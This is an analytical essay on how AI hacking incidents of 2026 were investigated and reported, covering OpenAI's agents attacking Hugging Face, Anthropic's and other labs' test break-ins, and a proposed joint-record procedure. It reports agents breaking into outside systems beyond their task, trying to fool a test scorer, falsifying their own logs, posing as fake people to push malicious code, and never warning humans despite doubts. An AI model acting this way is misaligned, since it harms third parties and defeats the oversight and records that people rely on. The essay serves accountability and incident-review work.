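OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts that it had picked. They asked for more and got another 200 or so, along with the full contents of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to carry on without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to carry on without it, saying that collecting everything would take too long.

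On the second visit, the reviewers estimated how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the agent behind only three of them. The sample was small, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so a review of the transcripts alone would have missed most of the attack.

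In the draft that OpenAI received on August 7, the reviewers stated that important events might be missing. Five days later OpenAI invited them back, and this time it supplied 1,196 transcripts. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board, a method the reviewers could understand exactly. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author. They estimate that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, including those from the earlier visits, contains a little over 90% of the board's activity between July 7 and 13.

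The right to describe the limits of the evidence seems to have given the reviewers some leverage. If OpenAI had not invited them back, it would have published its report beside an outside review based on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI may simply have wanted a better answer, though. This kind of leverage works only on a developer that cares what readers will think of the review.

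### Why the agents attacked

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

In its first post, on July 21, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The reviewers gave a different explanation. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof that it has broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on the test, and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that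 had obtained the flag in the wrong way. So they started looking for ways to fool the scorer. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other test runs, which could show how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not have the scorer the agents were worried about. It checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their calculated answers and passed.

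By August 26 OpenAI had accepted most of this. It wrote that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases reasoning about the scorer kept them trying to break into Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. It still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two explanations overlap, because agents did look for solutions at some stages and hundreds of them took part. OpenAI had read the reviewers' drafts by then, and the reviewers say their work informed its report, but an outsider can't tell whether they changed OpenAI's mind on this point or it reached the same conclusion independently.

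The correction matters to other labs because it changes which precautions they take. A lab that thinks the agents were trying to get the answers will hide its answers better, which would not have prevented this attack. If it accepts the reviewers' explanation, it will also remove impossible tasks from its tests and examine how its agents expect to be scored.

The reviewers also learned from the transcripts how the agents dealt with doubts, which they could not have learned from Hugging Face's server logs. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some that it was unethical, but they joined the attack anyway, often to help the other agents. The reviewers searched for agents that had considered warning a human and found between three and six, but none of them warned anyone.

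### Logs that the agents had altered

Some of the agents learned to falsify their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made the log show something other than what happened when it ran a command. The cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but the same method would mislead a human reader. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier entries, apparently without success.

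An earlier search for deception had missed this falsification, and the reviewers found it only on their third visit. They can't rule out subtler ones, since a good falsification would be hard to detect. Every account of the incident that relies on the transcripts, including OpenAI's, has this weakness. The problem is probably small in this case, though it may be larger after the next incident, because the agents had to take visible steps to set up the falsification, and the reviewers found crude tests but no better attempts that fell short of a perfect forgery.

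### An AI analyst that had taken part

Most of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read in six days, and many ran to millions of tokens. The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model wrote well over a thousand pages for them. It once overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

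Sol also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers had a second AI analyst check the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. The reviewers did not catch Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

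The problem also occurs with Anthropic's models. Anthropic tested some new monitors on an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. After reading the model's reasoning, the monitors also treated the systems as simulated and would not have flagged the incident.

The reviewers' count of agents on the message board is more certain than their figure of 700 attackers, because the count came largely from a text search, while the 700 came from Sol's classification of the transcripts. Sol was charitable to the agents, so the reviewers probably undercounted cases of deception. They suspect that Sol also made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check. Even so, three people working without AI could have covered only a small part of this evidence in the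 time.

### Hugging Face's absence

In describing how they worked, Wijk and colleagues say they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and sent drafts to OpenAI, but they do not mention interviewing anyone at Hugging Face or sending a draft there. For technical details of the break-in, they relied on timelines the two companies had written.

Hugging Face could have helped with at least two problems. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the reviewers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In a test of this method, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI supplied exact times for only 20 actions, whereas Hugging Face had published a timeline to the minute. The reviewers wrote only that agents gained control of the application on Modal on the morning of July 9, which is consistent with both companies' times,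 even though those times conflict.

Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs could also have exposed false entries in the transcripts. If an agent's transcript shows one command and the log of the server it attacked shows another, someone has altered a record.

Hugging Face might also have pressed for answers to different questions. To judge whether its defences had worked, it would want to know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day. The reviewers suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what.

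### What the reviewers admitted, and what their critics said

The concern is reasonable and has nothing to do with money. A lab runs a much greater risk of an embarrassing report if it invites outsiders than if it invites nobody. If reviewers are harsh, labs may stop inviting them, and the public will learn less about the next incident. So even reviewers who care only about safety have a reason to go easy on their host. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest and disclose those that remain, but no such policy can remove this one while labs are free to refuse a review. These reviewers at least noticed the pressure and told their readers about it, whereas the experts in the experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists did not notice that they favoured the side they thought had hired them.

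The reviewers did not say which passages it had affected. Their praise is the obvious part to be wary of. They called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the review "an excellent precedent", and they would have lost something by writing the opposite. Their findings about the agents are less suspect because they are alarming and reflect badly on OpenAI.

Readers who commented on the review online criticised OpenAI much more harshly. One objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and asked why no outsider had examined the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company could redact it. This reader wanted outside reviewers to have the same access and editorial freedom as the American accident board, by law if necessary. A third thought the reviewers should have withdrawn when they learned agents had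 been organising before the period they could study properly.

The reviewers' defenders point to the second and third visits, which greatly widened the evidence, and the reviewers stand by their conclusions. The return visits answer part of the complaint about access but not the complaint about scope, because OpenAI let the reviewers see more transcripts without letting them ask more questions. Withdrawing would have been a poor choice, since the public would have lost the correction about the agents' motives and the discovery of the altered logs. But the critics are right to object to the word "independent", which both OpenAI and the reviewers used, because although the reviewers formed their own views, they could not get evidence or publish it without OpenAI's consent.

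### METR's own standard

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, labs would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and outsiders would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents of this kind in a report on several large developers.

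An investigation would first establish what the agents did and why, including whether they deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR also suggested leaving out parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The review at OpenAI did much less than this.

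| What METR proposed | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the activity from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for earlier cases | Outside the agreed scope |
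| A judgment on the developer's repairs | Outside the agreed scope |

METR had allowed for narrower first inquiries that would give the public basic facts sooner, and the review is best seen as one of those. The reviewers' lack of access to the model is the hardest gap to fill. Withdrawing the model even from OpenAI's own researchers was a sensible precaution when it had just broken into another company, but this prevented the reviewers from testing how it would have behaved with different instructions.

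The developer controls everything on METR's list of what investigators need, so an investigation could fully meet the proposed standard without anyone speaking to the victim.

### The agreement with Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The terms are more generous than OpenAI's. METR has an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR may also read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

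The agreement was useful before the investigation had produced any findings. A developer has a good reason to check that its evidence is complete if it expects outsiders to ask. Anthropic had announced three incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which included the fourth incident.

Eight weeks from September would have ended in November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings about the four incidents by early December. The Anthropic report on METR's home page is about a different subject, how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The delay is not in itself a bad sign, because METR expected full investigations to take weeks or months and the agreement allows for more time. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigation is still progressing or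 has stalled.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

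These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to outside evaluators can still tell them something company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge which happened here.

The dismissals could weaken future reviews, whoever is right in the dispute. In August the reviewers depended on OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and described those researchers as forthcoming. Since then, three of their colleagues have lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with METR, and researchers may now answer the same questions more cautiously. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Anthropic's agreement addresses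 part of this problem by giving employees advance permission to share confidential information with METR.

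## Incidents with a testing contractor or an unnamed victim

Hugging Face could challenge OpenAI's account because it had noticed the attack, kept its logs and announced the break-in under its own name. AI models broke into several other organisations during tests in 2026, and most of those victims remain unnamed. In many of these cases the developer had hired a contractor to run the test, so a third company also had an interest in how the incident was described.

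### A search through old test runs

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. It began notifying the organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

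In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, which was false. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

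Anthropic did not name the three organisations. By July 30 it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest break-ins happened in April, so a victim that deletes its logs after a few weeks might have had none left to check Anthropic's account against.

The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out milder ones.

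### From misconfiguration to misalignment

In July, Anthropic said it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It wrote that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's and said it was encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own.

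Anthropic changed this explanation in two steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), it still blamed poor operational security but added two faults in the models' behaviour. On September 9, it called the behaviour misaligned and described the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

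Anthropic reached this judgment partly through experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers showed each result the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge this, but it took the harmful actions about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

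The result that most encouraged Anthropic in July was that the research model backed off after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

The September account is more credible than the July one because it is worse for Anthropic and relies on more than the model's own explanations. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of at least that incident. However, AI graders classified much of the evidence, and Anthropic had not yet examined the January incident in the same depth.

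Another lab that read only the July post might have fixed its network settings without changing its models. Anthropic now recommends that outside testers check that a task can be solved and monitor each run as it happens. It also recommends that prompts tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. A false statement about the environment can make a model doubt genuine evidence, whereas an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

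### Irregular and the word "misunderstanding"

All four break-ins happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several leading labs. In a July post, Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". This wording implies that both companies were at fault but doesn't specify what either had told the other. Anthropic also called the problem a misconfiguration that neither company had known about. Meta, another customer, more bluntly called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

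Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to controls on internet access. It also argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. The misunderstanding may have arisen because Irregular thought of a connection as a normal option while Anthropic assumed there was none. Irregular promised to document each test's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". Neither company reproduced the instructions or messages that would show what each had expected.

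The two accounts also differ on how many test scenarios went wrong. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single scenario, in which its engineers had chosen a company name that matched a real web address. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 attack, but not the malicious package or the research model's break-in. Irregular may have meant that its customers' disclosures all had the same underlying cause, but someone who read only its post would think the problem was narrower than it was.

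The companies also emphasised different parts of the instructions. Irregular stressed that the model had received its target's internal addresses and had gone outside them "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic admitted that none of the prompts had said which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, but Irregular's makes the models look disobedient, while Anthropic's makes the test look carelessly designed.

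Anthropic disclosed a fault of its own in the January incident. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the command to do so from working. The model tried seven more times before the session ended, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. If Anthropic had blamed only the contractor's open connection, readers would not have learned about the misconfiguration.

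Outsiders cannot check Irregular's post, because it contains no logs or transcripts and names neither the customers nor the victims. Irregular wrote that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it didn't give the number of simulations, so readers can't work out how many incidents that means. Irregular says companies should share evidence such as transcripts only under "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time". That is a fair precaution, since a transcript may expose a victim's weaknesses or a lab's secrets, but it doesn't help readers judge this post.

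Irregular could see several labs' models attacking the same real website, so it had evidence that no single lab had. It also had commercial reasons to be discreet about its customers. Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the firm would not say whether the flaw had affected other clients. It said there were "no current open issues" but would not clarify whether that covered undisclosed incidents as well as faulty settings.

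Another client became known six weeks later, when Google confirmed its case. Irregular wrote, in a post that appears to predate that confirmation, that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Confidentiality may have prevented it from mentioning Google. But a contractor that waits for each customer to comment first can't warn the public about a customer that chooses not to.

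### Disclosure after a journalist calls

The Information, a technology news site, made Meta's case public, and Meta confirmed it on August 5. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". The Information's sources said the model had also altered the internal environment of the company it entered. Meta's quoted statement omits this detail, which matters for judging the damage. The article quotes Meta and Irregular but not the victim, which it could not identify.

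Google kept its case private for longer. Willison (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, writes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only on September 18, after the newspaper contacted it. Google said the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

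Google's explanation is weak on both points. A system's owner can usually judge better than the intruder whether an intrusion did harm, because the owner has to check what the intruder touched and replace any exposed passwords. The public has Google's assessment of the harm but not the three companies'. Stopping also offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic's research model stopped too, then failed to stop in most of the replays. Google may have had better evidence about Gemini, but readers would need to see it to judge.

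OpenAI had disclosed its own case with Irregular in early August. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI wrote that its model had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI did not name the website there either.

### A government body reports on its own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had an incident in late July and published its *Incident Report* about a week after detecting the problem. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

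In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent deceptive messages to the project's maintainers, but a maintainer rejected the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI was more specific than Irregular about its own mistakes, and other testers can act on each of its admissions. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and admitted not reconsidering this quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits.

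AISI is a public body, so it has less commercial reason than Irregular to avoid upsetting customers, but it is not a neutral investigator of its own test. It depends on labs for access to models with their safeguards switched off, and it assured readers that it is "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It said it intended to have METR review the incident too.

AISI also reported that it had found no real-world harm from the incident. According to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical report, an outsider who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The outsider then warned publicly that the code was malware, and the agent used a second fake account to argue back. "No harm" may be a fair summary if harm means stolen data or damaged systems, but it leaves out the time volunteers spent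 dealing with an impostor and what they thought of being test subjects.

The report does not name the project or the people. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there and to inform the users the agent had contacted. Removing malicious material protects other users, but it also erases the kind of public traces that outsiders used to reconstruct part of the Hugging Face attack.

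AISI can contradict a developer because it runs the models itself. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models behaved better. In September, Anthropic had suggested that improved training was the reason. The other explanation is that newer models more often realise they are being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear in real use. Anthropic was cautious about its results, because in its simulations the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This dispute would matter to another lab choosing between better training and more realistic tests, and an account approved by both organisations might have left it out.

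### A victim that wrote its own report

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* is an account by the affected party, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It describes three events in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend, agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch reported that the agents had not accessed any private data.

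Epoch's title is much more direct than the testers' titles, making it clear straight away that agents tried to break into someone's website. Irregular's title refers only to "recent incidents", and AISI's to "unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing". The victim's wording makes it harder to forget that an outside organisation was affected, though it is not necessarily more accurate.

A website's owner can tell from its own server records which pages an agent requested and whether it got in, and Epoch knows better than anyone who its staff are. Its assurance about private data is therefore better informed than a developer's would be. But Epoch also has an interest in giving that assurance, because it publishes AI benchmarks and needs people to trust it with data.

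Server records would not normally show that the visitor was an agent in an alignment evaluation, so Epoch presumably learned this from Trajectory Labs or someone else who knew about the test. Only the people running the test could explain what they had told the agents to do, and whether impersonating staff was part of the exercise or something the agents did without instruction. The victim can therefore establish what reached its website, but needs the tester's evidence to explain why.

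### What an unnamed victim cannot contradict

Because the victim of the attack by Opus 4.7 was anonymous, readers had to rely on Anthropic's account. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had stolen credentials and gained access to the database, and called this the most serious impact it had found. In September, it added that Claude had downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private chat histories and deleted a user account. The public had only the milder version for six weeks, with no named victim who could object to it.

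In its September account, Anthropic wrote that Claude stopped when the victim company's system became unresponsive. Anthropic did not say whether Claude had crashed the system, an employee had shut it down, or it had failed for an unrelated reason. The victim's engineers may know, and their answer would help establish how much harm the attack did and whether any of the victim's defences worked.

Anonymity also makes it impossible to count the victims. The labs report that Anthropic's models broke into four organisations, Google's into three, and OpenAI's and Meta's into one each, for a total of nine. The true number is probably lower, because Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same website. Anthropic found traces there of earlier intruders, which it suspects were other AI agents. Models from several leading labs may therefore have attacked one small company, with each lab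 reporting its own part separately.

An unnamed victim can't easily defend its reputation either. Irregular wrote that the website "lacked several common security practices" and that most leading models could easily have broken into it. This description suited Irregular because it made the incident look less alarming. The victim could dispute it only by identifying itself as the company with the allegedly poor security.

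None of the victims in the Irregular cases appears to have said publicly why it stayed anonymous, but several reasons are likely. A company that had not noticed an intruder would reveal that failure to its customers by coming forward. It might also attract new attackers before it had finished its repairs, or lawsuits from users whose messages Claude had read. The security company that leaked its credentials to Mythos 5 would probably be especially embarrassed, because it sells protection against this kind of mistake. Some victims may also want to do business with the labs.

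These reasons justify leaving out the victim's name, but not all of them justify leaving out its evidence. Anthropic said it was withholding most transcripts "to protect the organizations affected". Those organisations may have wanted this, but it also meant that Anthropic alone decided how much of its models' behaviour the public would see. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch. None of them answered, and he could not ask victims whose names he did not have.

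A victim's name sometimes becomes public even when the developer withholds it. In October, Anthropic described more of its agents' activity on outside websites without naming the sites. Two sources then told the New York Times, as Willison quotes it, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. The submissions may have been harmless, but people can judge them better if they know that they involved a government's visa system.

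A detailed report can also help other victims discover that they were affected. After outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites. According to its statement, which Willison reproduces, it found edits by the agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. A company that reads only that a model entered "a third-party service" would not know what to search for. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, warned in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that "there are victims of these models we might not know about".

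An outside investigator could speak to the victims in confidence and publish what they said without their names. The terms Anthropic announced for METR's inquiry cover Anthropic's transcripts and employees, but do not mention the organisations that Claude entered. If METR does not hear from these organisations, its findings on the damage will depend on the records of the companies that caused it.

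## Writing one record that keeps the disagreements visible

Opponents sometimes write a text together without first settling their disagreement. English judges can order opposing experts to do this, and rival theorists of consciousness did it voluntarily in a study published in 2025. A developer and the organisation it harmed could draw on both examples to write a shared record of the facts, without either being able to block the other's explanation.

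### Opposing experts in English courts

Each side in an English civil case may have its own expert. Under rule 35.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the judge can order the experts to discuss the issues, agree where they can, and write a joint statement. The statement lists the points on which they agree and disagree, and summarises their reasons for disagreeing. The Academy of Experts' *Experts Joint Statement* adds the basis of each agreement, any further work the experts recommend, and an explanation of any significant change of opinion.

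The rule makes it safer for experts to concede a point. Nobody may refer at the trial to what the experts said in their discussion unless the parties agree, and the parties are free to reject anything the experts agreed. In a judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal said the rule strikes a balance that takes account of the experts' need for "a free discussion". Experts don't need their clients' permission to sign, because their first duty is to the court. An engineer at OpenAI or Hugging Face has no such duty to anyone outside the company.

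Joint statements can still fail. St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019) describes a case against a Manchester hospital trust in which the experts wrote 60 pages that did nothing to narrow the issues. In another case, the experts were suspected of deliberately failing to do the exercise properly. Keoghs' *A hands off approach to joint Part 35 expert reports* quotes a judge who found only about two of 41 questions put to the experts helpful and told parties not to use joint statements to argue their cases. *Meetings of experts and joint statements*, guidance from the accountants' institute ICAEW, gives the purpose as directing everyone's attention to the unresolved issues. A joint incident record therefore needs a short agenda, preferably not written by either company's lawyers.

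These complaints don't show how often joint statements fail, since judges have little reason to comment on the ones that work. Australian courts pioneered a further step, concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together and can respond to each other. The Ministry of Justice includes it in its practice direction for English courts. Researchers can measure the time either practice saves or ask judges whether it helped. Testing whether it makes decisions more accurate is much harder, because the right answer in most disputed cases is unknown.

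### Rival theorists who share an experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing theories design a test together and commit beforehand to what would count against each theory. The Cogitate consortium did this for two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Proponents of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how far a system works as a unified whole, and they look for it mainly towards the back of the brain.

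Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the rival predictions before the results came out, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the findings in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Leading proponents of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, co-wrote both papers.

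The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theorists had expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the researchers did not find one, although the same areas had responded strongly when the image appeared. They also did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that the other theory predicted. The consortium declined to declare a winner, and proponents of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

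So the rivals could agree on what the instruments recorded and still disagree about what it meant. Their earlier commitments also make it harder for either side to argue that a failed prediction never mattered.

After an incident, a developer and a victim can still make predictions before opening each other's logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face both began with the theory that the agents wanted to steal test answers. They could have agreed to count it as evidence against this theory if most of the agents already had the answers when they attacked. Someone would then have had a reason to check the transcripts for that. The comparison with Cogitate is limited, because the scientists could all examine the same data and weren't expecting to be sued over the result.

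### A procedure for an AI incident

These practices, together with the failures in earlier incident reports, suggest eight steps.

1. Preserve the evidence before repairing anything. Each side copies its logs and records the model versions, prompts and test settings. It also gives an outsider a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file. Both companies rebuilt compromised machines in July 2026, which was sensible but can destroy evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system it ran on, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out tampering.

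2. Exchange the relevant logs under limited confidentiality. The agreement should protect passwords, customers' identities, usable attack instructions and specific trade secrets, but let each side publish anything else it learns. If each could publish only what it already knew, the public would gain little, as in the invented ten-fact example. Companies should sign such an agreement before any incident, perhaps as part of a customer contract, while neither knows which of them will have more to hide.

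3. Agree a factual record, with all times on one clock and a source for each entry. Dubach recommends separate sentences for whether an intruder accessed something, modified it or published it. Otherwise a company can truthfully deny one of these and seem to have denied them all.

4. Write separate analyses. Each company explains the causes and judges the conduct of both sides under its own name. They publish at the same time, without exchanging drafts, because showing an opponent a legal team's analysis can end its privilege.

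5. List the disputes. Each entry gives both positions in a few sentences, the evidence that would settle the matter, and who holds that evidence.

6. Log the redactions, including who asked for each one, what kind of material it removed, and whether it affects the conclusions. The review by Wijk and colleagues is a useful model. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had removed details of how often the agents' computers reset, and that they did not think this mattered for understanding the incident. They negotiated the wording of such notes with OpenAI, but they could use the statement at the top of their report to warn readers of an important redaction if the two sides couldn't agree how to describe it.

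7. Let named third parties reply before publication. Each receives the passages about itself and has a few days to comment. If the authors reject an objection, they print it beside the passage, much as countries can have comments appended to an air accident report. Modal could then have corrected Hugging Face's wording before anyone read it.

8. Date every correction and keep the old wording visible. OpenAI added dated updates to its July 21 post. The summary by noze still has Hugging Face's original claim that the five stolen datasets held test solutions, so a reader who compares the two needs to know which wording came later.

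### The July 2026 incident as a shared record

The table applies the procedure to what the companies and the outside reviewers have published. "Agreed" means evidence from both companies supports the answer, and "disputed" means the published answers conflict. "Corrected" means someone has changed an earlier answer, and "unanswered" means nobody has published an answer. Dubach proposes similar labels (confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected), but none covers two parties who contradict each other.

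| Question | Published answers | Mark | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the break-in at Hugging Face begin? | July 11 | Agreed | Already settled |
| When did agents take over the outside application they used as a base? | July 9, at 04:01 UTC (Hugging Face) or 11:34 UTC (OpenAI) | Disputed | Both sets of logs, matched on one clock |
| What did the agents want? | Test answers (Hugging Face); answers as "a primary driver" (OpenAI); mainly information about the scorer (outside reviewers) | Disputed | People reading a random sample of transcripts, using categories both sides had agreed beforehand |
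| What did they take? | Material that included five customer datasets and four private code repositories; Hugging Face no longer states that the datasets held answers | Corrected | The benchmarks' makers comparing the files with the real answers |
| Which third parties did they compromise? | A Modal customer's application, but not Modal's platform; a user's account at "Organization 1" | Corrected on Modal; unanswered on the names of the customer and Organization 1 | Statements from those two, in confidence if necessary |
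| Which early warnings did staff miss? | Signs at OpenAI on May 26 and June 27; alerts at Hugging Face that nobody connected | Unanswered on why OpenAI let the test continue on June 27 | Notes and messages written that day |

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 were interested in both. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications carefully. If they hold up, a joint record could list the mixture of motives as agreed and limit the dispute over motive to which one mattered more.

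The row on warnings shows why each entry needs a source, not just the label "agreed". Only OpenAI can vouch for what happened on June 27, and Hugging Face's silence on the subject doesn't confirm OpenAI's account. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but this concession doesn't explain the decision its staff made at the time.

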